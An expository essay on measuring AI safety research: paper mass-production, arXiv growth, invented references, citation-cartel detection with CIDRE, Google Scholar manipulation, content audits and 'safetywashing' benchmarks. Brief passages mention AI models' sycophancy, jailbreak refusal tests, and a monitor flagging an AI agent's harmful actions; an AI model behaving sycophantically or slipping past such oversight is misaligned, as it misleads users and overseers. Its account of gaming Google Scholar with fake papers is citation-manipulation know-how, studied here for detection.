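The 113 papers that Hany Farid objected to were by Kevin Zhu, who had recently completed a bachelor's degree at Berkeley. Landymore reports in *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say* that Zhu launched Algoverse, a research programme for high school and college students. It charges each student $3,325 for a 12-week online course and expects them to submit work to AI conferences. Many of the students co-authored Zhu's papers. Of the 113 papers, 89 were due at NeurIPS in December 2025.

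That is about one paper every three days. Farid called the papers a "disaster" and suspected AI tools had done most of the work. Zhu would neither confirm nor deny that the papers were AI-written, but said the teams used standard tools such as spellcheck and reference managers, and sometimes used language models to copy-edit or clarify text.

The number is good evidence that Zhu can't have given each paper much attention, but it doesn't show what the students did. If a different team carried out each project, adding Zhu's name raises Zhu's own count but not the field's. The field's count rises because the course leads students to write papers they wouldn't otherwise have written. Algoverse also has an incentive much like a special-issue publisher's, since it earns more when more people who want a publication enroll.

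Landymore doesn't divide the papers by topic, so it is unclear how many would count as safety research. An investigator could find out by running the titles and abstracts through one of the classifiers that researchers have already used on conference papers.

The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship is a poor comparison for Algoverse because it supported PhD students, postdocs and professors instead of charging beginners, and it produced eighteen papers in total. One fellowship can't represent every safety programme, and those that train beginners on short projects would be a closer comparison. There appears to be no public evidence of a safety programme mass-producing papers in this way, but nobody seems to have looked for it systematically.

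### The surge on arXiv

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year for the first eight years and about 40% a year for the next two. They reached a record 42,152 in October, even though arXiv had just limited how many papers each author could submit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

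The growth doesn't seem to consist only of papers that arXiv rejected. In March 2026, arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page showed a total of 2,980,812 submissions. That total plus the 2,431 articles that arXiv had moved from elsewhere exactly equals the number of articles available to readers. If the September figure comes from the same series, it mainly counts papers that arXiv posted.

闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the other categories roughly doubled overall. Gault (2026) attributes the sixfold rise to computer science as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with the totals. If arXiv only doubled, a category that grew sixfold must have started with less than a fifth of all submissions, even if nothing else grew.

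arXiv blames part of the surge on thin papers, on AI-written ones and on "salami papers," in which researchers slice one study into several. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many of the low-quality papers. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit on submissions, argues that people using AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. Both can be true, and the total doesn't show how much of the growth is padding and how much is faster science.

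Invented references are one of the few signs of careless AI use that outsiders can check. GPTZero, a startup that sells a tool for finding them, examined more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Goldman reports that in at least 53 of them, GPTZero found references that no one could match to a real work. Some references had nonexistent authors or titles, while others distorted the details of real papers. Each paper had passed at least three reviewers. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but says a staff member checked every reference the tool flagged.

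The NeurIPS board replied that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the content of those papers was not necessarily invalid. An author might have written the paper and asked a model only to format the references. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, said that about half of the affected papers were probably generated by AI or written with heavy use of it. Software that detects AI-written text can wrongly flag human writing, so his estimate is less reliable than the count of false references.

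An error rate of 1.1% is far too small to explain the growth of AI safety research. If about 6% of the NeurIPS papers were on safety, as across large conferences that year, and they had the same error rate, around three safety papers would be affected. However, the check can't detect a worthless paper whose references are all real, so 1.1% is not an estimate of how many papers are worthless.

### What the extra volume does to trends

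Comparing topics by their share of papers corrects for growth that affects every topic equally, but the extra papers are unlikely to be spread evenly. AI tools can speed up a study that involves only prompting a chatbot much more than one that follows people for a year. Chatbot studies could therefore make up a larger share of the field even if nobody had changed their mind about what matters.

Mass production can also cause false positives in burst detection, which assumes that papers are independent. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 safety papers a year for five years, 50 of them on one topic. In the fifth year, a single programme adds another 50 papers on that topic, fewer than Zhu had at NeurIPS. The topic's share that year rises from 5% to 9.5%. With the usual settings, Kleinberg's algorithm finds a burst, because the burst state fits that year better by 7.3 and the penalty for switching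 is 1.61. To guard against this, an investigator can repeat the calculation without the most prolific group, or count the separate teams working on the topic.

A change in arXiv's rules can also lower the count. The Decoder reports that since late 2025, arXiv has required proof that a peer-reviewed venue accepted any computer science review article submitted to it. Gault describes the same restriction for position papers. A topic that relied heavily on reviews and position papers could therefore seem to decline in 2026 even if researchers were writing about it as much as before.

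Conference papers offer a rough check on whether mass-produced papers inflate the count, because they face much more scrutiny than arXiv preprints. *Whose Safety?* found that safety's share of accepted conference papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 6.4% in 2025. If mass-produced preprints explained the growth of AI safety, that share should have risen much less. Peer review is an imperfect filter, especially as submissions to the NeurIPS main track grew by 75% over those two years, but the rise is good evidence that unreviewed papers don't account for all the growth up to 2025. The arXiv figures for 2026 need more caution, because the cs.AI category had by then grown far faster than the rest of arXiv.

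## Can citation patterns reveal gaming in a small, close-knit field?

Researchers can inflate citation counts as well as paper counts. In a citation cartel, several journals or authors cite one another to raise their totals. A search for groups whose members cite one another heavily can find both cartels and honest specialists, because specialists read and build on the same literature. A useful test therefore has to estimate how often the members would cite one another if they weren't trying to raise their totals.

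*Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2021) introduced an algorithm that makes this estimate for journals, called CIDRE, short for "citation donors and recipients".

### How CIDRE works

The algorithm starts with a network of journals for one year. For each pair of journals, Wᵢⱼ is the number of citations from papers journal i published that year to papers journal j published in the previous two years. Only these citations count towards j's impact factor. Kojaku and colleagues built a network for every year from 2000 to 2019, covering 48,821 journals.

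They then sorted the journals into communities, which roughly match research fields, according to which journals cited which over the whole period. From these communities the algorithm calculates how many citations to expect from i to j:

λᵢⱼ = (citations i gave × citations j received × citations from i's community to j's community) / (all citations i's community gave × all citations j's community received)

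In the null model, large journals give and receive more citations, and journals in the same field cite each other more, but no two journals have a special tie.

Counts also vary by chance, so the algorithm works out how likely it would be to see at least as many citations as i really gave j. It uses the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events:

p = 1 − Σ λʷ e^(−λ) / w!, summed from w = 0 to Wᵢⱼ − 1

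If λ is below 1, the algorithm uses 1 instead, so that a single citation between two tiny journals never looks suspicious. A link is excessive if p is very small after a correction for testing so many links, and if more than half of i's citations to j, counting papers of any age, go to papers from the previous two years.

Clarivate, which publishes impact factors in its annual Journal Citation Reports, looks for the same concentration on recent papers. In an example from Clarivate (2020), one journal supplied nearly 17% of all citations to another, but nearly 25% of the citations that counted towards the cited journal's impact factor.

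The algorithm discards every link that isn't excessive and gives each journal two scores:

donor score = citations the journal gives to the rest of the group over excessive links / all citations it gives

recipient score = citations the journal receives from the rest of the group over excessive links / all citations it receives

The group starts with every journal. The algorithm removes any journal with both scores below 15%, then recalculates the scores of the rest, because removing one journal can lower its partners' scores. It repeats this until no more journals drop out. The remaining journals form clusters joined by excessive links, and the algorithm reports each cluster whose members exchanged at least 50 citations.

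### Two examples with five journals

Suppose journals A, B and C publish research on mosses, while D and E publish research on flowering plants. The table shows how often each journal cited recent papers in the others and in itself.

| Citing journal | A | B | C | D | E | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 68 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| B | 67 | 61 | 32 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| C | 31 | 31 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
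| D | 20 | 20 | 10 | 225 | 225 | 500 |
| E | 20 | 20 | 10 | 225 | 225 | 500 |
| Total received | 200 | 200 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |

A and B look like a cartel, since each gives about a third of its citations to the other. If only size mattered, A would give B about 200 × 200 / 1,500, or 27 citations, and it gives 68. But the moss journals gave 500 citations in total, and 400 of those went to moss journals. Allowing for this, the expected number is

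200 × 200 × 400 / (500 × 500) = 64

Chance alone would produce 68 or more about a third of the time. No other link stands out either, so the algorithm reports nothing.

Now suppose A gives B another 132 citations, making 200, and most of A's citations to B are to recent papers. B's impact factor rises by about two-thirds. The totals for A's citations given and B's citations received are now 332, and the expected number becomes

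332 × 332 × 532 / (632 × 632) ≈ 147

The chance of seeing 200 or more citations from A to B is about 0.002%, so the link is excessive. A's donor score and B's recipient score are both 200/332, or 60%. The other three journals have no excessive links, so the algorithm removes them and reports A and B.

The extra citations also raised the expected number from 64 to 147. In a field with only three journals, a deal between two of them changes the model's estimate of what is normal. If A had given B only 40 extra citations, B's impact factor would still have risen by 20%, but the expected number would have been 87 and the actual number 108, so the algorithm would not have flagged the deal. Moderate gaming is harder to detect in a small field.

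### Testing it on suspended journals

Clarivate sometimes suspends journals with unusual citation patterns by withholding their impact factors. Kojaku and colleagues compared the results of their method, CIDRE, with 22 groups of journals that Clarivate had suspended for citing one another excessively. CIDRE found 12 of the groups, 11 of them in or before the year of the suspension. Three standard methods for finding communities in networks found none of the 22.

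Most of the groups CIDRE missed had few citations between members in the data, partly because the index omitted some retracted papers. In one case, adding back two retracted papers was enough for CIDRE to find the group.

The algorithm also flagged 159 groups that Clarivate had not suspended. In 93 of them, more than a fifth of the citations within the group came from a single paper or a single author. Some had ordinary explanations. Two crystallography journals required authors who used the program SHELXL to cite the paper describing it, which raised the impact factor of the journal that published it. The *Keats-Shelley Journal* printed an annual bibliography with 40 pages of references, and without it the impact factors of seven other literature journals would have been at least 57% lower.

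Other cases are harder to judge. In 2019, two medical journals required authors to cite a guideline for reporting surgical cases that had been published in a third journal. One of the guideline's authors was an editor of the third journal and of one of the two that required the citation. When the guideline no longer counted towards the impact factor, a new version replaced it. A standard guideline can be useful, but this one also raised the third journal's impact factor by about a quarter.

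Kojaku and colleagues therefore treat the flagged groups as cases for experts to examine, not as proven cartels. Clarivate likewise told Retraction Watch (2024) that it does not "presume a motive or accuse these journals of wrongdoing." Its suspensions are also an imperfect standard for testing an algorithm, because their number depends partly on which journals Clarivate covers. It suppressed four impact factors in 2023 and 17 in 2024, after adding 7,200 journals. According to Retraction Watch (2025), only four of the 2025 suppressions were for citation stacking, Clarivate's term for excessive citation between journals.

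### Do safety and ethics researchers form separate camps?

No published study appears to have run CIDRE or anything like it on AI safety. The best-known network study of the field, *Mind the Gap!*, looked at who writes papers together. It covered 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences and reported 83.1% homophily, meaning that about five in six links between co-authors joined two people who were both in safety or both in ethics. Because the figure measures only co-authorship, it can't show whether anyone trades citations.

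The figure also depends on how the study labelled people. It classed a paper as pure safety if the paper matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both, then labelled authors based on their papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed.

The homophily figures leave no room for a mixed group. The study reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were to other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were to other ethics researchers. For every 100 links within safety, this implies about 36 links between the two sides and 77 within ethics:

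(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) ≈ 83.1%

But a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because that paper would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. The links between the sides must therefore involve people with mixed records, whom the study seems to have assigned to one side or the other. Assigning them differently would change the 83.1% figure.

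If people chose co-authors at random, about 51% of links would join two people on the same side, compared with the 83.1% observed. Some of that difference comes from the labels rather than from a preference for one's own side, because a shared paper helps determine both co-authors' labels. Suppose everyone writes three papers, each equally likely to be on safety or ethics, and is labelled by whichever topic has the majority. Two people who share one paper will have the same label 62.5% of the time, even if they ignored each other's field when choosing co-authors. The study's comparison, which shuffled the labels among authors, doesn't account for this.

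The study also found that the two sides depend on a few linking authors. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore arises because a few people in the network have very many co-authors, not because of the divide between safety and ethics.

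Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected by five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The two groups do seem to be separate, but much less so than the 83.1% figure suggests.

### Why honest specialists cite one another

A researcher who studies discrimination in lending and one who studies sparse autoencoders have little reason to write a paper together or cite each other. They work on different problems, probably trained in different departments, and may never attend the same conference. Separate communities would therefore appear even if neither side tried to exclude the other.

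Shared training has a similar effect. PhD students learn the literature from their supervisors and often continue to cite the same papers after they leave. If a fellowship gives 30 newcomers the same reading list, their papers will have similar references. The newcomers may also cite the programme's mentors often, because the mentors wrote some of the papers on the list.

In a small literature, people will cite each other even if they choose references purely on merit. Suppose 20 researchers have written all 40 papers on a topic, two each. Each researcher's next paper cites 20 of the 40, and friendship has no influence on the choice. Each researcher then has about a 76% chance of citing at least one paper by any given colleague, so about 57% of pairs will cite each other. With the same habits, only about one pair in 10,000 would cite each other in a field of 2,000 researchers and 4,000 papers.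 Agent foundations, with 37 papers in one conference count, is much closer to the smaller field.

A preference for citing one's own group can distort rankings even without an agreement. *The network of law reviews* studied 45 student-edited American law journals and 45 peer-reviewed ones. Each kind tended to cite its own kind, most strongly among student-edited journals that cover all of law. The study calls this a "tacit" cartel. The word "cartel" is confusing here because editors who never made a deal could produce the same pattern, though the pattern affects rankings either way.

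Zoologists have already disputed whether heavy citation within a specialist field was gaming. In June 2020, Clarivate withheld the impact factor of *Zootaxa*, a very large journal about naming and classifying animals, because it cited itself so often. Taxonomists and their societies protested, and by the end of July Clarivate had agreed to reconsider. *Zootaxa* was back in the rankings that September.

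In *Are publications on zoological taxonomy under attack?*, Pinto, Mejdalani and colleagues (2021) compared *Zootaxa* with similar journals. They found that it cited itself more than the others did, and that its size and subject only partly explained the difference. They attributed the rest to taxonomists' habit of treating *Zootaxa* as if it were the only journal that published taxonomy. If they are right, the anomaly Clarivate detected was real but did not result from a scheme.

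CIDRE ignores a journal's citations to itself, so it would not have flagged *Zootaxa* for self-citation. But a similar problem could arise in AI safety if an investigator treated each company or forum as a journal. A team that invented a method and wrote most of the early papers on it would have good reasons to cite its own work heavily, and so would everyone else who used the method have good reasons to cite that team.

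### Do papers funded by technology companies favour one another?

There is a similar suspicion that papers funded by large technology companies disproportionately cite each other. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. According to the papers' acknowledgements, large technology companies helped fund 4,801, other funders supported 25,190, and the remaining 19,820 had no recorded funding. The study covers AI in general and doesn't report on safety papers separately.

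Gnewuch and colleagues introduced a measure called the Citation Preference Ratio:

ratio = citations to papers with a given type of funding / (all citations × that type's share of papers)

If company-funded papers make up 10% of papers and receive 15% of citations, their ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means a group's share of citations equals its share of papers. The ratio for company-funded papers had passed 1 by 2021. The ratio for unfunded papers had been falling since 2019 but stayed above the ratio for company-funded papers until 2022.

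This ratio also relies on a null model, but a much cruder one than CIDRE's. It assumes every paper would get the same number of citations, whatever its topic, age or usefulness. A high ratio is therefore worth investigating, but favouritism is only one possible explanation.

The best evidence that company-funded papers get more citations is the median number of citations, which was 86 for company-funded papers, 44 for those with other funding and 10 for unfunded ones. Gnewuch and colleagues instead emphasise that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, which tends to be higher for smaller groups. Suppose a group has 100 papers, and its most cited paper has 400 citations, the next 200, the next 133 and so on. Its h-index is 20, or 20% of its papers. A group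 of 400 papers with the same mix of quality would have an h-index of about 40, or 10%. The group with other funding is about five times the size of the company-funded group, so much of the gap between 12% and 4% could come from size.

The study also overstates how well funding type explains citations. It reports a correlation of 0.133 between the two and says that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation, but the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

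The evidence for a closed circle is weak. The share of citations going to company-funded papers was two percentage points higher in company-funded papers than the average for the three groups, and about three points higher than in the other two groups, since the average includes the companies' own papers. But the other two groups exceeded the average by even more when citing papers from their own group. Company-funded papers also cited only slightly newer work, with references 4.79 years old on average, against just over five years for unfunded papers.

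Quality or resources could explain the higher citation counts. Companies can hire well-known researchers and pay for experiments that few universities can afford. They also release tools that other people need, such as PyTorch, a library Meta created for building machine learning models, and researchers who use it often cite the paper describing it. Topic matters too, because 58% of company-funded papers were on language processing or computer vision, large fields with many researchers who might cite them.

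An investigator could try to separate these explanations by comparing papers from the same subfield and year, excluding those that introduced a popular tool or dataset. Experts could also rate the papers without knowing who funded them. If company-funded papers still received more citations than other papers with similar ratings on the same topics, favouritism or the company's reputation would be a more likely cause.

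Better funding records would also help. Company staff may not list their salaries in the acknowledgements, so some of their papers could count as unfunded. The study also leaves out NeurIPS, which was missing from its database. Its data end in 2022, before most conference papers on AI safety appeared.

### Why Google Scholar can't settle the question

Google Scholar is attractive for studying citations in AI safety because it includes preprints and web documents that stricter databases omit, but it is easy to manipulate. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers invented a scientist at an invented university, used ChatGPT to write 20 papers under that name that cited only one another, and posted them on three preprint sites. Posting fake papers on arXiv was harder because it requires a new user to have an email address from a credible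 institution or an endorsement from an existing user.

Google Scholar soon credited the invented scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19. Twenty papers that each cite the other 19 are enough to produce those numbers. When one of the sites later deleted the papers, their citations remained. The team also bought 50 citations from a company, and all 50 appeared in five papers. Four of those papers were in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry, although the invented scientist's field was fake news.

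In *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, Richardson (2025) complained that almost a year after a cat named Larry became Google Scholar's most highly cited cat, the service had apparently taken no action.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a measure for finding bulk purchases of citations. A researcher's c²-index is the largest number n such that n papers each cite that researcher at least n times. An index of 12 puts a researcher in around the top 1% of the scientists they examined. Five authors with suspicious profiles scored between 23 and 45.

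A researcher can have a high index without gaming citations, because many papers may each cite a pioneer dozens of times. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore also measure the share of a researcher's citations that arrive in bulk. Some Nobel laureates had an index above 40, but bulk citations made up only a small part of their totals. The measure would help find purchased citations in AI safety, but it would miss unnecessary references added by 50 friends in one paper each.

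Another of their checks would be unfair to safety researchers. The suspicious authors had 96% fewer citations in Scopus than in Google Scholar in their peak year, compared with 43% fewer for similar authors. Scopus mostly omits preprints, so an honest researcher whose citations come mainly from arXiv preprints would also show a large drop. The problem extends to computer science more generally. In *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, a computer scientist told Retraction Watch that there is no reliable baseline and that the truth lies somewhere between Scopus and Google Scholar.

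Even a citation that is certainly fake doesn't prove that the person it cites did anything wrong. In one case, three researchers found a reworded copy of their own arXiv preprint under the names of six authors who didn't exist. Its reference list included many irrelevant papers, apparently to raise someone's citation count, and the three then found more fakes of the same kind. The researchers who gained the most citations denied any involvement and said they had asked for the fakes to be removed. Two of the people who exposed the scheme acknowledged that someone could plant such citations to discredit a colleague.

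### What a fair test of AI safety would need

AI safety appears to have no documented citation cartel. But nobody seems to have searched for one systematically, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists.

A search would need better citation data. Databases of journals and conferences miss many references in company reports and forum posts, which usually cite other work through links. The groups CIDRE missed show how such gaps can hide a real exchange of citations. Gaps can also make an innocent group look closed if the database records its citations to its own papers but not its links to other people's posts.

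Detecting gaming in AI safety would also require a null model for authors or teams. CIDRE compares journals, but most AI safety papers appear on arXiv or at a few large conferences, so any deal to trade citations would be between people. The model would have to account for each person's topic, number of papers and publication dates. It should also account for shared employers, supervisors and co-authors, which is difficult because the people most likely to trade citations are friends and colleagues. Treating all citations between colleagues as normal would miss most trading, but making no allowance for these ties would flag almost every laboratory.

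Reading the text around a citation could help reveal gaming. *Deep Graph Learning for Anomalous Citation Detection* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) defines a citation as anomalous if the two papers have little in common, the citation has no clear purpose, and the citing paper contains too many citations to people connected with its authors. This definition would clear many specialists who cite colleagues for good reasons. However, Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated anomalies, so it isn't clear how well it would work on real ones.

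If few teams trade citations, even a fairly accurate test would mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose five of 500 safety research teams trade citations, and a test flags half of them and 2% of the others. It would flag two or three guilty teams and about ten innocent ones. Publishing their names could do serious damage in a field where people know one another and a few funders support many of the teams. An investigator should first read the flagged papers, check whether the references are relevant, and ask the authors why they included them.

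## What does reading the papers show that counting them misses?

Readers can learn about a whole field by asking the same questions about every paper in a sample, a method researchers call a content audit. The auditor writes questions answerable from the text, such as whether another team repeated the main experiment, and rules for doubtful cases. People or language models then read each paper and record the answers, a step called coding.

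Auditors who read only famous papers can't generalize to the rest of the field. A random sample avoids this problem, but a small one can miss a minor topic, so auditors often draw a set number of papers from each topic. They then have to weight each topic's results by its share of all papers before giving a figure for the whole field.

Two readers should also code the same papers separately. Auditors usually compare the answers with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance and helped check the labels in *Whose Safety?*. Low agreement usually means that a question is vague. Kappa can't detect mistakes that both readers make.

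Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worked more loosely, reading 383 papers in full, adding their own keywords and refining the list as they went. This suits an unfamiliar literature because nobody has to guess the categories in advance, but another team would find it harder to repeat. They accepted that their judgement had biased the labels somewhat, but thought the effect was minimal because there were so many papers. A large sample averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct a bias that affects every label in the same direction.

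### A pilot audit of ten papers

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* sets out an audit plan that was registered publicly in advance, which makes it harder to change the questions after seeing the answers. The plan calls for two coders and a random sample of at least 30 papers from four sub-areas: RLHF, red-teaming and safety evaluation, mechanistic interpretability, and robustness. Each paper gets a yes or no on each of five markers. The results so far come from a pilot of ten papers that the author coded alone.

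| Marker | Papers with it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial testing | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Explicit discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting of results | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim. When a sample of n papers contains no cases at all, the upper end of this kind of interval is

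3.84 / (n + 3.84)

That gives 28% for ten papers and would give 11% for 30. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. The interval supports that conclusion only if the ten papers are representative of the field and the author coded them correctly.

The pilot's mix of topics strongly affects the results for some markers. All four papers on red-teaming or robustness reported worst-case tests and none of the other six did, so the 40% is the share of pilot papers on those two topics. Those topics make up about 32% of the papers in the four closest categories of *Whose Safety?*, so if the same pattern held, the conference mix would have given about 32% instead.

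The verification marker also misses checks made after a paper came out, which is when other teams usually repeat a study. Several teams later tested the claims made for sparse autoencoders, for example, but the original papers would still have scored zero. To find out how often anyone verifies safety research, an auditor would have to look for replications among the later work that cites each paper. The pilot also has no comparison group, so it can't show that safety researchers verify less than other AI researchers do. It is too small to describe the field, but it is a good reason to finish the full study.

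The same work includes a separate audit of eight influential alignment papers, each scored 0, 1 or 2 on eight principles. A second reader scored three of the papers and gave the same score in 20 of 24 cases. The weighted kappa, which penalises a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement, was 0.79. That is a good result for the scoring rules, but it is based on only three papers.

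The audit's text describes independent verification scores as near zero in every group, but in its results table only the red-teaming papers score zero. RLHF papers average 0.75, and the interpretability and robustness papers score 1, which stands for strong internal checks without an outside replication.

All eight papers scored zero on uncertainty, although nine of the ten pilot papers had passed the uncertainty marker. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* explains that authors acknowledge limitations in prose but rarely provide a structured list of assumptions and possible failures. But under its own rules, an unstructured discussion of uncertainty should earn a 1. The two samples may differ, or the author may have applied a stricter standard in one audit.

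### What kind of evidence safety papers use

Language models can audit far more papers, though less deeply. *Whose Safety?* used one to record the kinds of evidence in the titles and abstracts of 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. One paper can use several kinds.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
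| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits of systems | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only about 24 of the safety papers studied people. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because authors may leave small user studies out of their abstracts. The project checked its labels for topics and mentions of harm against a second model's, but not its labels for evidence types. Part of the gap between safety and ethics papers also reflects where the project draws the line between the two fields. Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain a ninefold difference in how often the two fields study people.

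Automated metrics are the right choice when the claim is about what a model does. For example, a program can test 10,000 times whether an attack makes a model reveal a password, applying the same check each time. A panel of volunteers would be slower and less consistent. Automated tests are also safer when a model's mistakes could hurt someone, and researchers can rerun them on every new model.

Automated tests are the wrong choice when the claim depends on how people behave. Suppose a company has a monitor that flags suspicious actions by an AI agent and passes them to an employee. An automated test can show that the monitor flags 95% of harmful actions, but not whether the employee, after 200 false alarms, still reads the next alert before clicking "approve". If she doesn't, the 95% is a poor measure of how safe the company is.

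Many tests also leave out the information that would connect a score to harm. In another content audit, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% tested only for risks that researchers had already defined, 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and 68% looked at single exchanges rather than longer conversations. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished degrees of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Of all 210 benchmarks, 94% acknowledged uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer, much as nine of the ten pilot papers had discussed their limitations.

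A pass rate needs at least two more numbers before it says anything about harm:

expected harm = number of requests × failure rate × average harm per failure

Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of requests for insults and 2% of requests for help with self-harm. If it gets a million requests for insults and a thousand for help with self-harm, it fails 20,000 times on insults and 20 times on self-harm. The self-harm failures still do more damage in total if each one is more than a thousand times as harmful as an insult. A benchmark that averages the two categories gives a safety score of 98% regardless of how common each request is or how much damage each failure does.

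Researchers can sometimes combine automated scoring with a smaller human check. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on how chatbots respond to teenagers' mental-health problems and had a language model grade the answers. The model agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled judgements. Most disagreements arose when the expert inferred something the text did not state. This comparison shows where the automated grades are least reliable, which researchers could not learn from the grades alone.

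The 93.8% figure is therefore not by itself a sign of bad research. A better audit would record whether each paper's main claim is about a model or about people, and whether the evidence fits that claim. Nobody appears to have published such an audit for AI safety.

### When a safety score measures capability

Another problem with automated metrics is that a score can improve without any progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general ability. If bigger models do better on a test whatever their developers do about safety, a company can train a bigger model and present the higher score as a safety advance. The paper calls this safetywashing. It is a form of metric gaming, though a company can do it unintentionally.

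They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. A technique called principal component analysis found the weighted mix of those scores on which the models differed most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's score on one test, rescaled so that all the tests have the same average and spread, and the w's are the weights. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are in the same order, and −1 means they are in reverse order.

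| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.31 |
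| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The first four safety benchmarks were more strongly correlated with capability than the tests of general ability typically were with one another (about 0.68 on average). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability or to the computing power used in training. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and answered more questions about dangerous subjects correctly, so capability doesn't improve every kind of safety.

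#### A worked example

Calibration shows how the problem arises. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. This matters for safety because users need to know when to distrust an answer. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If a model states the same confidence c every time and is right a fraction a of the time, the score splits into two parts:

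Brier score = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The Brier score has two parts. One is the calibration error, and the other becomes small when the model is nearly always right, whether or not its confidence is lower on the answers it gets wrong. Subtracting the Brier score from 1 gives a "safety score" on which higher is better.

| Model | Stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Calibration error | Second part | Safety score |
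|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| New | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| New, overconfident | 98% | 90% | 0.0064 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The safety score rises from 0.76 to 0.91 between the old and new models. Both are perfectly calibrated, so all of the gain comes from accuracy. The overconfident model still scores far higher than the old one, even though it is worse calibrated.

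The same thing happens with real models. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score in language models. Using only the calibration part of the score (or its square root) lowered the correlation to 0.20. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, where accuracy may hardly change, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

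#### How far the argument goes

A safety benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety. New cars are both faster and safer than old ones, and a crash test would still measure their safety. Similarly, more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions. Ren and colleagues accept this, and argue that safety researchers should therefore work on problems that bigger models won't solve. Their argument about priorities is sensible, but it depends on the correlation continuing.

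A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, because a test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues say this too, but a funder who rewarded low correlations would still encourage some useless tests.

The correlations might also have a common cause. A rich developer can afford both a larger model and more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together even if neither affected the other. The sample is also small, with 26 models, many of them from the same families. If the models were independent, an estimated correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9, and one of 0.4, the study's cut-off for a low correlation, would have an interval of about zero to 0.7. The benchmarks at the top of the table are therefore clearly tied to capability, but those near the cut-off are hard to classify.

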